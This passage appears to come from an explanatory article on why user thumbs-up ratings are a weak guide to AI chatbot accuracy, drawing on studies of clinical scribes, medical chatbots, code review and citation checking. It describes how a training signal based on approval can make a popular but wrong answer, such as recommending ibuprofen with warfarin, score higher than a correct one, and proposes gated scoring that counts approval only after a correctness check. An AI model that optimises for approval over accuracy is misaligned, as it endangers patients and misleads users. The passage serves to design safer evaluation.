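Comments make thumbs-downs more useful because they show which faults have a common cause. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* reports that some clinicians complained that the agent had attributed words to the wrong speaker. The developers switched to a speech recognition service that identified speakers better, and these complaints fell significantly.

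*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) used software to group clinicians' comments about AI tools that write up medical appointments. Some groups were about wordiness or overly formal language, even after the researchers had filtered the comments for safety problems, so a person still has to decide which complaints point to a danger.

Hospitals can also try to predict which answers users will reject. Unell and colleagues built a predictor that estimates this risk before the chatbot answers, using the question, the user's job and department, and the choice of AI model. It gave a randomly chosen rejected case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen accepted one 72% of the time. But to catch 158 of 168 rejections, it had to flag 346 of 427 questions, which would hardly reduce the reviewers' work. A stricter setting flagged only 25 questions, and users rejected the answers to 22 of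 them, but it missed the other 146 rejections.

Those predictions also reflect how demanding each user is. The predictor would tend to send the cardiologists' questions for extra checks but not the nurse practitioners', although an error is more likely to go unnoticed if the user is easily satisfied. Unell and colleagues also acknowledge that a rejected answer may be correct.

User reviews of medical chatbots may be an even weaker guide to accuracy. *Do No Harm?* (2026) compared automated measures of made-up or inaccurate content with the numbers of positive and negative reviews for 1,000 popular medical chatbots. All the correlations were close to zero, between −0.04 and 0.07. But chatbots with more users received many more reviews of both kinds, which could hide a relationship with accuracy. Using the share of reviews that were negative would have been a better test.

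### Checking what happened

For some tasks, a company can check the result instead of asking anyone's opinion. If a chatbot writes a program, the company can run the program against a set of tests and reward the chatbot if the program passes. This takes little effort once somebody has written the tests, but it checks only what the tests cover.

Whether programmers act on a suggestion is a less direct check of its quality. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that people new to a project changed their code in response to 16% of an automated reviewer's valid comments, while the most experienced contributors did so for 3.3%. The researchers suggest that the comments may be more useful to newcomers. But newcomers may also be more willing to accept a poor suggestion, in which case a code change would show only that the programmer approved of the suggestion, as a thumbs-up does.

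*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) adds that a programmer can accept an edit or close a discussion without fixing the problem. It cites a company that reported a 73.8% resolution rate for automated comments, but that figure doesn't show how many underlying faults were fixed. To find out, the company would have to examine the revised code or rerun a test that failed before the change.

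Doctors' use of AI drafts has a similar limitation. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), physicians used AI-written text in their final notes for 57% of 384 hospital discharges. Missing details remained the main concern, and a doctor who keeps a paragraph may not notice what it omits.

Citations let a company check factual claims against a source. A program can easily confirm that a cited document exists, but a person or another model has to read it to see whether it supports the claim. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, describe Scout, a Duke University tool that links every claim about a patient to the relevant note or test result. When reviewers checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand in an earlier trial, they found no fabricated content. If those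 claims were typical, the rate of fabrication is probably below 1.6%.

Citations can't show what an answer has omitted, so the Scout trial measured completeness separately. It found that people using the tool produced more complete work.

A company could also wait to ask for a rating until the user knows the result. In the earlier example, lay raters approved 720 correct answers and 160 wrong ones. Suppose half the people who had approved a wrong answer later discovered the problem and changed their minds. That would leave 80 approved wrong answers, and the share of approved answers that were correct would rise from 81.8% to 90%.

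The improvement depends on how often an error has consequences that the user notices. Many people could take one ibuprofen tablet with warfarin and feel fine. If only 2% of those who had approved a wrong answer noticed any harm, the correct share would rise to 82.1%. Delayed ratings therefore work better for common, visible failures, such as a travel booking that turns out not to exist, than for rare medical harm. The people worst affected may also be the least likely to answer a follow-up question.

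Later events can also depend on things other than an AI tool's accuracy. At Stanford, a tool flags patients for possible hospice care, and clinicians agree with it for 81% of the patients they assess. Only 20% of the patients they agree on are then referred to inpatient hospice care. The other 80% weren't necessarily errors, because a referral may also depend on the patient's wishes and whether a bed is available. The clinicians judge only whether a patient may be suitable, so their agreement rate is a better measure of the tool's accuracy than the referral rate, although it relies on their judgement.

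### Limiting what thumbs can change

If users can judge an answer's tone but not its accuracy, the company can restrict what it learns from their clicks. One way is to count approval only after an answer has passed a check of correctness:

score = correctness + approval, if correctness is at least 0.7

score = correctness, otherwise

Suppose the answer recommending ibuprofen scores 0.1 for correctness and 0.9 for approval, while a correct answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.6 for approval. The wrong answer fails the check, so its approval isn't counted and its total is 0.1. The correct answer's total is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. An answer that fails the check can't outscore one that passes, however high its approval, whereas with a weighted average it could. Han and colleagues at Meta suggested a similar rule for heart reactions, using a helpfulness score.

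As with the weighted average, this works only if the check can find the error. If the check misses the drug interaction, the more popular wrong answer still scores higher.

Another way is to write several versions of an answer that contain the same facts, then choose the style that works best based on users' clicks. The company would have to check that the facts are the same and that important information is equally prominent in each version. A patient is more likely to miss a warning at the end of a long paragraph than the same warning in the first sentence, so moving it might look like a change of style but could make the answer less safe.

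Users may also mark a chatbot down for asking clarifying questions, as they marked down the writing assistant that made them plan first. Experts should therefore decide which warnings and questions an answer must include, and user ratings can influence the rest.

The right combination of remedies depends on what users can see when they click:

| Task | What the user can see | What thumbs can help with | How to check correctness |
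|---|---|---|---|
| A rhyming birthday poem | Whether it rhymes and suits the person | Content and style | The user's own verdict |
| Code that might crash | Whether it runs | Finding crashes that the tests missed | Automated tests |
| Code that might be insecure | Whether it runs, but not whether it is safe | Clarity of the explanation | Security tests and expert review |
| A summary of a patient's record, for a clinician | Errors about facts they know, but few omissions | Choosing summaries for review | Comparison with the record, plus a random sample for experts |
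| Advice on combining medicines, for a patient | Clarity and tone | Style, once the answer has passed a safety check | Pharmacists' criteria and random expert checks |
| A tax position | The size of the bill, but not whether the position is lawful | Clarity of the explanation | Review by a tax expert, then the result of any audit |
| A travel booking | Whether the booking exists, once they check or arrive | Reporting failures after the event | The booking company's records |
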